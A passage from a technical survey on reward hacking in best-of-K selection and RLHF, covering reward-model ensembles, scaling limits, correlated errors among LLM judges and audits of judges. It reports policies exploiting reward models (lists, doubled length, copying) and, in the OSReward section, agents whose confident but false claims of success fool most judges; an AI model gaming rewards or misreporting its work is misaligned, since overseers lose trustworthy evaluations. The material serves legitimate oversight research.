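| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
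| Five pretraining seeds, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Five pretraining seeds, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

The mean rule did best with these evaluators. With the smallest ones, subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better on summaries (73.1% against 72.1%).

The reference model was trained on the same human preferences as the evaluators, so it may have had the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on those preferences, to compare responses. Its comparisons also favored the ensembles' picks over those of single models. Varying the pretraining seed gave a significant further gain for summaries, but for dialogue the differences between kinds of ensemble were not significant.

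The more pessimistic part of the paper concerns ensembles used as a training reward. After reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues inspected the outputs and found five flaws that the ensembles with different pretraining had failed to prevent:

- About half the dialogue replies used a list format, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected replies in the human data.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
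- Reddit summaries also copied much longer passages from the original post.
- News summaries trained for factual consistency became very short.
- News summaries also left out numbers, which made them less specific.

Training against individual members produced similar changes, although only three of the five reached the 50% rate for lists. The human data contained a slight preference for longer summaries and for copying, which training greatly amplified. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members disagree about borderline cases but extrapolate in the same way to responses far from their training data.

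Best-of-K selection can only favor styles the model already uses. If 8% of a model's replies were lists, 32 candidates would include at least one list 93% of the time. If every ensemble member gave lists a large enough bonus, the ensemble would then select a list most of the time.

### Why the two papers reach different verdicts

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-K selection. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. The source of diversity does not explain this difference, because Eisenstein and colleagues used more varied ensembles and still reached the more negative conclusion.

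Labels are a better explanation. With synthetic labels, any consistent preference in the data is correct by definition, since the gold model that supplied the labels also judges the result. The 25% of labels that were wrong had no shared pattern for the proxies to learn, so each proxy's response to them probably depended heavily on its seed. Consistent with this, Coste and colleagues found that disagreement within the ensemble started much higher when labels were noisy. Averaging and cautious rules work well against errors that vary by seed, but neither works against a consistent bias in human labels, such as favoring longer answers, because every member can learn it.

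To judge success, Coste and colleagues mainly checked whether the gold score fell, while Eisenstein and colleagues also read the outputs and looked for specific flaws. In both papers, ensembles beat single reward models at best-of-K selection. Eisenstein and colleagues found their clearest evidence of reward hacking in reinforcement learning, which moved the model much further from its original behavior than choosing among 64 candidates did.

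The number of candidates each paper searched also matters. Gui and colleagues prove that if a flaw affects only the top fraction δ of responses by score, it can change the winner's average quality by at most 1 − (1−δ)^K times the range of quality. For a flaw in the top 0.01%, this bound is 0.6% of the range at K = 64 and 71% at K = 12,500. A test with 64 candidates can therefore miss a flaw that could strongly affect the larger search. But even a search over 12,500 candidates cannot reveal a bias in the gold model if that model supplies the synthetic labels.

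### How much search the training data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the number of training comparisons affects quality. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They show that with M comparisons and a limit B on the KL divergence, the attainable gain in quality grows roughly as √min(log M, B). Raising B to allow more search therefore stops helping once B reaches roughly log M.

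Their model has a large set of possible responses whose qualities are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The average gain over a response chosen without any knowledge of quality is then at most

σ·√(2·min{B, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from B comes from applying the same inequality for the average of a sub-Gaussian variable to quality. The limit from M holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others. Even someone who knew the exact quality of every compared response could do no better than pick the best relevant one, and on average at most 2pM of them are relevant. The average quality of the best one grows only as the square root of a logarithm, as with the largest of K errors.

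Aouad and colleagues show that a gain of this order is achievable by comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their complete ranking. A suitable proxy then achieves a gain of at least a constant times σ·√min{B, log(p√(2M))}, provided p√(2M) is at least 4. Random label errors change the constant but not the form of the law.

The upper limit applies however one uses the comparisons. Within this model, an ensemble trained on the same M comparisons can use them more efficiently but cannot exceed the limit. Real reward models also have knowledge from pretraining, which the theory leaves out, and they generalize to responses nobody has compared, which the theory represents only crudely, through p.

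Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and had each one choose among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold gain across all values of K. For the smallest proxies trained on clean labels, a linear fit in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a fit in √M and 57.1% for a fit in M.

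A line in log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference was not significant. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M fit significantly better. The experiment increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the larger training sets were also more varied. The results therefore give strong evidence that returns diminish, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

For best-of-K selection, B is about log K − 1. Setting this equal to log(1 + 2pM) suggests that the useful number of candidates grows in proportion to M once pM is large. If p = 0.01, the upper limit on the gain stops rising at about 165 candidates with 3,000 comparisons and about 16,000 with 300,000. Increasing both comparisons and candidates a hundredfold raises this limit only from 2.9σ to 4.2σ.

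These values of K are not recommendations, because nobody knows p for a real system and the theory's guaranteed gain stops growing at a much smaller K, about 20 candidates with 300,000 comparisons. The experiment tested how high the peak was, not a formula for where it occurs. A developer who wants to search much further should collect more comparisons and measure where the turning point occurs.

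The theory also does not predict the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Its ideal proxy scores each response by its expected quality given the comparisons, so selecting harder with it never lowers average quality. Searching past the limit would only waste computing. Selecting harder with a learned proxy can lower average quality, because learned proxies give confident scores even to responses the comparisons contain little information about.

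### Cheaper alternatives to an ensemble

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one. In *Upcycled and Merged MoE Reward Model for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Fu (2025) tries to get some of the benefit of an ensemble from a single network. The method copies parts of a reward model into several "experts", fine-tunes them on preference data, and averages their weights into a network of the original size.

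Fu tested best-of-K selection with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter gold model. The win rate rose quickly up to 16 candidates and then leveled off, with no reported decline up to 128. Merged models did better than the original reward model, and those built from more experts did better still. But Fu compared merged models with ensembles only in reinforcement learning and on labeled pairs. On pairs testing harmlessness, ensembles of four were right 59.0 to 60.4% of the time, and merged models were right 56.4 to 58.0% of the time. A merged model produces only one score per response, so it gives no measure of disagreement.

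*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* takes another approach, replacing the standard reward model with a Bayesian one.

This 2026 paper compared three proxy reward models in best-of-K tests on 1,000 prompts with up to 405 candidates. The standard model gave its own picks higher scores than the other two gave theirs, but the gold model scored the standard model's picks lowest and the Bayesian model's picks highest. The gold model and the proxies were all trained on the Unified-Feedback dataset, so the test could not detect biases that they had all picked up from it.

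Exact answers avoid that problem. *From Curiosity to Caution* uses a small extra network to penalize unfamiliar responses, and tests on GSM8K what that network should learn to predict. With 512 candidates and the best setting for each target, predicting a random network's outputs improved accuracy over the reward model alone by about 4 percentage points, while predicting the reward model's internal representation improved it by about 10. The second target probably works better because it measures unfamiliarity by the features that the reward model uses to score responses.

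## How often evaluators make the same mistakes

The reward models in each ensemble in those experiments shared a pretrained model or a set of training labels, so shared mistakes were likely. Judges from different companies might err more independently. Several researchers have tested this by giving many judges the same items, checking their verdicts against known answers and counting how often the judges are wrong together. These tests involve no search, because the items are fixed in advance.

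### Nine judges from seven companies

Kohli used models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek as judges. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. For example, "a dog is running on the beach" implies "an animal is outdoors". One hundred people had labeled each item, and their most common answer counted as correct.

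Each of the nine judges was wrong on 28 to 36% of the 1,000 items. Kohli coded wrong verdicts as 1 and right ones as 0, then computed the correlation between each pair of judges. The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39. At that average, the nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

All nine judges were right on 290 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same average error rate would all be right on about 29 items and all be wrong on almost none. When the nine gave the same label, as they did on 319 items, it was right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous label would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases.

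To measure how much shared errors reduce a panel's accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges vote independently. The simulation used each judge's actual error rates, such as how often it chooses "contradiction" when the right answer is "neither", measured separately for items on which people disagreed little, moderately or a lot. It drew every vote independently from these rates and took the most common label. The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time. The real panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best judge, at 71.8%. Independent judges who are each right only 68% of the time can reach 94% together because their wrong votes are split between two labels and rarely outnumber the right ones.

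Errors coincide partly because some items are hard for everyone. But controlling for difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only 7% of the gap with three difficulty levels and 13.5% with ten. Human disagreement is an imperfect measure of what language models find hard, since an item can be obvious to people and still mislead every model. The simulation counts such cases as shared error, which is appropriate here because averaging the judges would not remove the error, whatever its cause.

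A more serious reservation is that some of these shared "mistakes" are defensible minority readings. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data on which people disagreed most, and on 22 no label was chosen by at least half of the annotators. Ambiguity does not explain the whole result, however, because the effective panel size was still only 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

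Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness to the judges' answers did not help, leaving the effective size between 2.15 and 2.18. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, the effective size fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

### Other judging tasks

Kohli repeated the test on two more sets of sentence pairs and on RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. Of these, RewardBench is the closest to best-of-K selection. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) report similar figures for the commercial task of checking whether a product description supports a claim such as "color: silver". They used 21 judges, combining seven models with three prompts each.

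| Task | Judges | Mean error correlation | Effective panel size | Panel accuracy | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, MNLI | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 9 | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing an explanation, AlphaNLI | 9 | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two responses, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Product attributes, SynthAVE | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.0% | Below the panel |

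The effective sizes are very close, but in SynthAVE the panel did better than each individual judge. Its unanimous verdicts were also more reliable. An expert checked 100 of them and overturned none, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%. The expert overturned 12 of 300 split verdicts.

SynthAVE's accuracy figures are generous, though. The program that created the product descriptions also supplied a label for each, and when the panel agreed with that label, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it without human review. These cases made up 89% of the data, and all 400 of the expert's checks came from them. The program's label therefore backed up each unanimous verdict the expert checked, while Kohli's unanimous verdicts had no such additional support.

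In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on a harder problem. The judges read records of AI agents using computers and decided whether each agent had completed its task. Human annotators had labeled all 1,019 records. The best judge was right on 89.7%, and a majority vote of the top three added only about one percentage point.

Sun and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of about 0.71 among the top judges, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two good judges agree mostly because both are right, so kappa must be converted to an error correlation, which can be done roughly. Suppose two judges are each right on 88% of records and each accept half of them. A kappa of 0.71 then means they disagree on 14.5% of records. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of two disagreeing judges is wrong, so each judge is wrong alone on 7.25% of records. Each is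 wrong on 12% in total, so both are wrong on the remaining 4.75%, compared with 1.4% if their errors were independent. The error correlation is then about 0.31, somewhat lower than Kohli's. Independent judges with this accuracy would have a kappa of 0.58, so accuracy alone accounts for most of the 0.71.

*OSReward* attributes the judges' shared errors to their heavy reliance on the agent's account of its own work. Accepting an unfinished task was every judge's most common error and made up two-thirds of all errors. The judges saw screenshots and the agent's description of its thoughts and actions. Changing which screenshots they saw altered 5 to 7% of verdicts, while removing the agent's description altered 22.7%. A failed attempt that ended with a confident claim of success therefore fooled many of them. On 284 hard cases, chosen largely because human annotators had disagreed about them,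 the best judge scored 69.7% and the average judge 52%.

### Which evaluators err together

Choosing judges from different companies reduces shared errors only a little. In Kohli's panel, the average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different companies. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the panel's effective size to 1.93. Using different models still works better than using different prompts. In SynthAVE, three models with one prompt each were right 91.8% of the time, while one model with three prompts was right 89.9% of the time.

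Models' errors may overlap more as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even when they come from different providers. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

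A panel of better judges can be more accurate even if their errors are more correlated and the panel's effective size is therefore smaller. Averaging leaves an error variance of at least ρσ², where σ² is each judge's error variance and ρ is the correlation between judges' errors. Better judges have a smaller σ². If a new generation of judges halves σ² from 1 to 0.5 while ρ rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the variance that averaging cannot remove falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

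Combining evaluators of different designs might reduce shared errors more than combining evaluators from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two "decision models" with three language-model judges, using 5,003 judgments from seven benchmarks with human labels. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text, while the language-model judges reason before answering. The main runs took place in September 2026.

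Rao and Callison-Burch found that decision models and language models made much the same mistakes as judges. Where the decision model Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, 50.3% would have matched, because there were few answers to choose from. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Because of this overlap, passing a decision model's uncertain verdicts to a language model added little accuracy, though it saved money. The best such combination beat the best single judge by only 2.7 points, even with the threshold for passing on a verdict chosen in hindsight.

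Some of this overlap may be harmless for selection. On six of the seven benchmark sets with graded scales, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings than people did, perhaps because the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Such harshness counts as shared error in a fixed-item test, but it doesn't change which candidate best-of-K selection picks if it lowers the scores of all candidates for a prompt equally.

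### The rate at which every model is wrong

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, argues that people combining models should measure β, the share of questions that every model gets wrong, instead of average correlation, which describes pairs of models. A system that picks one of the models' answers will get all of those questions wrong, so its accuracy cannot exceed 1 − β, whether it picks by vote, by a learned rule or by any other method. It can beat the best single model by at most the share of questions that the best model gets wrong and some other model gets right.

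Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, leaving out dedicated reasoning models. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 questions from the MATH-500 benchmark, a fraction (β) of 0.052. The best model scored 83.6%, and a perfect selector would have scored 94.8%.

Seventeen cases are few, so Chen uses the Clopper–Pearson method to get a lower limit on β. This limit is 0.030, the smallest β at which the probability of 17 or more such failures in 330 questions is at least 2.5%. With 97.5% confidence, no selector could exceed 97.0% on questions like these, a gain of at most 13.4 points if the best model's score is treated as exact. The limit is easy to compute once a set of questions has been graded, and it can show that a planned system isn't worth building, but it doesn't guarantee any gain. If the models never all fail the same question, the lower limit on β is zero and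 the method can't rule out any level of accuracy.

The ceiling applies only partly to evaluators. When K = 2 and every evaluator prefers the worse response, that response also has the higher mean score. With more candidates, the response with the highest mean score can be one that no evaluator ranks first. For example, if two evaluators score three candidates (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), the third has the highest mean. If it is also the best response, averaging selects correctly even though both evaluators rank a worse response first.

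### Equal correlations, different outcomes

Chen proves that pairwise correlations cannot determine β for three or more models. The following example, with numbers chosen for illustration, shows why. Two panels of three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 55 | 40 |
| Exactly one wrong | 0 | 45 (15 for each model) |
| Exactly two wrong | 45 (15 for each pair) | 0 |
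| All three wrong | 0 | 15 |
| Best possible selection | 100 right | 85 right |
| Majority vote | 55 right | 85 right |

In both panels every model is wrong on 30 questions, and every pair is wrong together on 15. The correlation between any two models' errors is therefore the same,

(0.15 − 0.3²) / (0.3 · 0.7) = 0.29,

and so is the effective panel size, 1.9. But β is 0 in panel A and 0.15 in panel B.

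The last row shows that β does not determine the accuracy of a majority vote either. Panel A has the higher ceiling, but its majority vote is right on only 55 questions, fewer than any single member gets right. Panel B's vote reaches its ceiling of 85. Effective panel size gives the variance of the average error, which is 0.11 in both panels, but the accuracy of a majority vote depends on how often more than half the members are wrong, and that can differ between panels with the same variance.

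On real data, estimates of β from pairwise figures were too low. Chen fitted a statistical model in which each language model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each question and answers wrongly when the score is below a cutoff. Chen chose the cutoffs to match each language model's error rate, and the correlations between scores to match, as closely as the method allows, how often each pair is wrong together. The fitted model predicts that all 67 language models fail on 2.3% of questions, less than half of the 5.2% observed. A simpler version with one correlation for all pairs predicts 2.1%. Its underestimate grew with the number of language models, from none for a pair to a factor of 2.5 for all 67.

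Chen attributes this to a few questions that every model gets wrong, a pattern that a statistical model built from normal distributions represents poorly. That is plausible, but errors in the answer key or the grading program would look the same, and with only 17 cases, a few such errors would matter. Sampling alone also leaves considerable uncertainty. For the simpler version, the 90% interval for the ratio of observed to predicted failures is 1.7 to 3.4.

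The form of the question had a large effect on how often all the models failed together. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA benchmark. When Chen removed the answer options and had 18 models write their own answers, all 18 failed on 10 of 79 questions. With only a few options, some model in a large pool will usually pick the right one, even if only by guessing.

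A low β is therefore weak evidence that a panel of judges is useful, because their verdicts usually have only two or three possible values. In *OSReward*, at least one judge was right on 99% of records, but a pool containing one judge that accepts everything and another that rejects everything would reach 100% and be useless. In Kohli's main test β was 0.051, so perfect selection among the nine verdicts would have been right 94.9% of the time. At least one judge was right on more than four-fifths of the 280 items that the actual vote got wrong, so the difficulty was in knowing which judge to believe.

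### Models that solve the problem themselves

Agreement is more useful when the models work out their own answers. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), Qwen3-235B wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. Four models (Qwen, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates. The system chose the candidate whose final answer matched the most of these four answers.

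Liu compared this with two single-model selection methods: self-scoring, in which the model rates each candidate from 0 to 10, and self-consistency, which selects the most common answer among the 12 candidates. The table shows the percentage of problems each method got right.

| Benchmark | Problems | Self-scoring | Self-consistency | Panel of solvers | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
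| AIME 2024 | 30 | 30.0 | 36.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 93.2 | 95.2 | 96.6 | 98.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 674 | 62.2 | 65.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| GPQA | 198 | 26.3 | 33.3 | 35.9 | 53.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1,000 | 43.9 | 43.8 | 46.2 | 48.9 |

The panel scored highest on every benchmark. Its largest gain, on AIME, amounts to six problems. The gain on OlympiadBench is more convincing because it was measured on 674 problems. On GPQA, the gain over self-consistency could be due to chance.

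Liu attributes the advantage to less correlated errors. Across five benchmarks, the average error correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between models of the Qwen family and 0.47 between models from different companies.

### How often the whole panel agrees on a wrong answer

When all panel members give the same wrong answer, the error can't be detected from their votes. Liu calls the rate of such cases the shared-error floor and derives a formula for it from four quantities: the members' average accuracy a, their error correlation ρ, the panel size M, and the probability s that a wrong member gives the most tempting wrong answer.

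Each problem has a probability p that any given member solves it. Across problems, p follows a beta distribution with parameters ak and (1 − a)k, where k = 1/ρ − 1. This gives an average accuracy of a and makes the correlation between two members' errors exactly ρ. For a given p, all M members fail with probability (1 − p)^M, and if they do, they all choose the tempting answer with probability s^M. Averaging over p gives

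The floor is s^M · ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j), where the product runs from j = 0 to M − 1.

If four members are each right 70% of the time, with ρ = 0.47 and s = 0.5, all four fail on 11.4% of problems and agree on the same wrong answer on 0.7%. If their errors were independent, these rates would be 0.8% and 0.05%. Raising s to 0.8 increases the rate of agreement on the same wrong answer from 0.7% to 4.7%.

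The formula assumes a single common wrong answer. Liu also gives a version for several, which replaces s^M with the sum of s_j^M over those answers. The next table compares both versions with the observed rates.

| Benchmark | Observed floor | One tempting answer | Several tempting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 0% | 1.1% |
| MATH-500 | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 4.0% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
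| GPQA (science) | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 14.3% | 41.1% | 15.5% |

Liu concludes that the floor is near zero on mathematics and noticeable on science. The claim about mathematics is too strong, because OlympiadBench consists of mathematics problems and has a higher floor than GPQA, a science benchmark. The formulas also underestimate most on OlympiadBench. The floor on MMLU-Pro is very high partly because models that are wrong must pick from the same nine wrong options.

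These rates are shares of all problems. They are higher as shares of unanimous verdicts, especially on GPQA, because the panel was rarely unanimous there. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA.

The GPQA floor comes from just six problems, which Liu examined individually. On two, the panel was right and the grading program failed to recognize the answer. On each of the other four, the models made the same assumption. In one case, all four models gave an energy per mole where the answer key gave it per gram.

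Liu calls the formula "parameter-free" because it has no values fitted to the observed floor. The selection method itself needs no labels, but measuring a, ρ and s requires problems with known answers. The formula therefore can't be used to detect a shared misconception in a field where nobody has checked the models.

### Why solving and judging give different results

Liu's solvers had a higher error correlation than Kohli's judges (0.47 compared with 0.39), so correlation alone cannot explain why the solvers' votes were so much more useful. One reason is the number of possible answers. Majority voting fails in panel A of the example because two models that are both wrong on a yes-or-no question must give the same answer. If the answer were a number, two wrong models would usually give different ones, and a wrong answer would seldom win a majority. Judging with two labels is like the yes-or-no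 case, and has s = 1 in Liu's notation.

Kohli compares the panel with its best member, while Liu compares it mainly with methods that use only the model that wrote the candidates. Liu acknowledges that voting may not beat the strongest member when members differ greatly in strength. On AIME 2024, the four-model panel was 70% accurate when it answered directly. Dropping either Qwen or DeepSeek raised this to about 77%, so the weaker members were lowering the panel's accuracy.

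Some of Liu's gain must therefore come from using better models than the one that wrote the candidates. To measure the benefit of variety separately, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from single models of the same average accuracy. Variety added 12.5 to 16.7 points on AIME 2024 but between −0.8 and 3.6 points on AIME 2025 and GPQA.

Chen's results fit this account. On hard questions, majority voting was on average 10 points worse than the best of the three models, across all 455 ways of choosing three from a pool of 15. When Chen used only models of similar accuracy, voting among three different models beat voting among three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. A panel can be much better than its average member and still worse than its best, but identifying the best member takes labeled data, so a developer who has none may reasonably prefer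 the panel.

Judging is also more vulnerable to search than solving is. A judge reads the candidate, so the candidate's wording can cause the judge's error, as when an agent's claim of success persuaded most of the judges in *OSReward*. Drawing more candidates makes such wording more likely to appear. Liu's solvers never see the candidates. They produce at most four different answers, and a larger K cannot change how many votes each answer receives. A larger K can only make a popular wrong answer more likely to be among the candidates, and once it is, further search does no more harm.

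This protection requires a way to tell whether two answers match. Liu extended the method to programs by treating two as equal if they produce the same outputs on a set of test inputs. When all the panel's programs produced the same outputs, they passed the final tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when the panel was split. Essays and medical advice have no similar check, so they still need evaluators that read the candidates.

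### Responses that fixed tests rarely contain

A correlation measured on ordinary items can be a poor guide to how evaluators behave on the high-scoring responses that best-of-K selection favors. Suppose four evaluators have independent errors with variance 1, except that all four add five points to the one response in 1,000 that contains a certain flaw. The flaw raises their average error correlation only from 0 to 0.024. The effective panel size is still 3.7 out of a possible 4, which would make this group exceptionally independent compared with the panels above.

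When the ensemble chooses from 1,000 candidates whose quality has variance 1, a flawed response wins almost 60% of the time. These winners' quality averages less than 0.5, whereas the winner's quality would average 2.9 without the flaw. If the test set happened to contain no flawed responses, the measured correlation would not reveal the problem.

Existing measurements indicate that the overlap in evaluators' errors depends on the items. In Kohli's data, the effective size was 2.40 on items whose correct label was "neither" and 1.85 on contradictions. The 96% repetition rate that Rao and Callison-Burch found is the closest to what happens in a search, because it concerns the errors about which one evaluator was most confident. But even those items were ordinary responses from existing benchmarks, not responses picked from a large pool because several evaluators scored them highly.

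## Audits of best-of-K selection with real evaluators

An audit of best-of-K selection draws several candidate responses per prompt, uses the evaluators to select one, and checks the selected response against an outside measure of quality. Running the selection is necessary to learn how the evaluators judge the responses it picks out.

### How much of the possible gain a judge captures

Landesberg audited one judge, GPT-5, on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four candidate responses. Llama 3.3 70B wrote three of them, one under a different system prompt, and the larger Llama 405B wrote the fourth. The data included a reference label between 0 and 1 for each response, which Landesberg used to measure quality while noting that it is only a proxy.

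The main result is the judge's recovery, the share of the possible gain from selection that it achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best candidates − quality of random picks),

with each quality averaged over prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge that does no better than a random pick and 100% for one that always finds the best candidate. It also equals one minus the ratio of the judge's regret to the regret of a random pick. It therefore settles whether selection beats picking at random, which a regret bound often can't do.

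GPT-5's recovery was 21.0%, with a 95% interval of 18.9 to 23.3%. GPT-5 picked the best candidate on 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% by chance.

### Agreement between prompts and within prompts

A developer who checked only the overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the labels, 0.47, would have expected better. But most of that correlation comes from differences between prompts, which don't matter for choosing among candidates. It is the sum of two terms:

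r = r_between · √(0.74 · 0.81) + r_within · √(0.26 · 0.19).

The first root contains the between-prompt shares of variance in the scores and the labels, and the second contains the within-prompt shares. Since r_within was 0.27, the second term is 0.06, and the remaining 0.41 comes from agreement between prompts. With the other quantities held fixed, a judge that could not rank candidates for the same prompt would still have an overall correlation of 0.41, and a judge that ranked them perfectly would have 0.63.

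In the normal model the within-prompt correlation equals recovery, and Landesberg found that the two were close for five other judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
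| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The match also held on 512 math problems with exact answers, where a within-prompt correlation of 0.30 went with a recovery of 30%.

Both measures depend on which candidates are included. The data included a fifth, deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, which the main audit left out. Including it raised GPT-5's overall correlation to 0.82 and its recovery to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at telling the four serious candidates apart. An audit should therefore use the kind of candidates the system will draw, usually several samples from one model. Landesberg tried this with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and measured a recovery of 2.2%, but on only 24 prompts, too few to conclude much.

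### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. Two responses to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. On 99% of prompts, at least two candidates shared the top score, so the system had to pick among them at random.

In Landesberg's simulation, rounding a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%. This suggests that a coarse scale alone reduces recovery only slightly, although Landesberg calls it a meaningful bottleneck. The larger loss probably comes from the judge giving the same round number to responses that it could tell apart if asked to compare them.

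A test on 7,000 pairs supports this. When GPT-5 scored the two responses separately, 59.8% of pairs tied and recovery was 21.1%. When it saw both responses and was asked which was better, 3.9% tied and recovery was 61.2%. In 3,662 pairs, the separate scores tied but the labels differed. GPT-5 chose a winner in 97.9% of these pairs in the direct comparison, and 78.5% of its choices were right. The 61.2% recovery is somewhat inflated because 500 of the 7,000 pairs set an ordinary response against an unhelpful one.

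The gain did not carry over reliably to four candidates. Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini compare all six pairs of candidates for each of 100 prompts. Recovery was 12.3%, compared with 26.2% when it scored each candidate separately, and the comparisons used 2.4 times as many tokens. Pairwise judging also did worse in a pilot with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, at 68.6% against 79.8%, but the pilot's numbers deserve little weight because the 79.8% is so far above the same judge's 21.0% in the main audit. In an analysis of 3,741 prompts, recovery rose from 20.7% to 51.3% with pairwise judging, but almost none of those prompts had a complete set of comparisons. Pairwise judging is worth trying, but a developer choosing among four candidates needs to test it with four.

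Accuracy on pairs also overstates how well judges choose from larger sets. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges of research agents, found that judges were less accurate when picking the one sound record of an agent's work from a group with four to seven flawed ones than when comparing it with a single flawed one. Some drop is inevitable, because the sound record must beat every competitor. If a judge prefers the sound record in 80% of pairs and the judge's errors are independent, that record beats all five of five competitors only 33% of the time.

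Another way to break ties is to score each response several times. On 500 prompts, averaging five scores from GPT-5 reduced the rate of ties for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The five scores are an ensemble of one judge with itself, so averaging them evens out random variation but doesn't correct the judge's consistent mistakes.

### Reward models from three families

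Afrin and Shihab audited actual ensembles built from five reward models. Three were versions of DeBERTa, a small language model from Microsoft, and the other two were based on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B. The candidates came from two very small generators, SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and Qwen2.5 with 500 million. They measured quality with a sixth reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, which they kept out of every ensemble. The next table gives results for 200 test prompts with 32 candidates each, on the scale of the standardized scores.

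| Generator | Evaluators | Effective panel size | Error variance | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1 | 1 | 1.80 | 1.19 | 1.80 |
| SmolLM2 | 4 | 1.56 | 1.09 | 0.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.07 | 1.27 | 1.72 |
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 1.49 | 1.28 | 0.69 | 1.45 |

Four evaluators from three families were equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Using four evaluators instead of one cut overstatement by 33% with SmolLM2 and 46% with Qwen2.5, but regret by only 10% and 16%.

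These differences confound the number of evaluators with the choice of models, because the single evaluator was always the same DeBERTa model and the larger ensemble added stronger models to it. With Qwen2.5, one pair of DeBERTa models had a regret of 1.44, as low as with all four evaluators. The Llama-based quality measure also has the same blind spot as a gold reward model.

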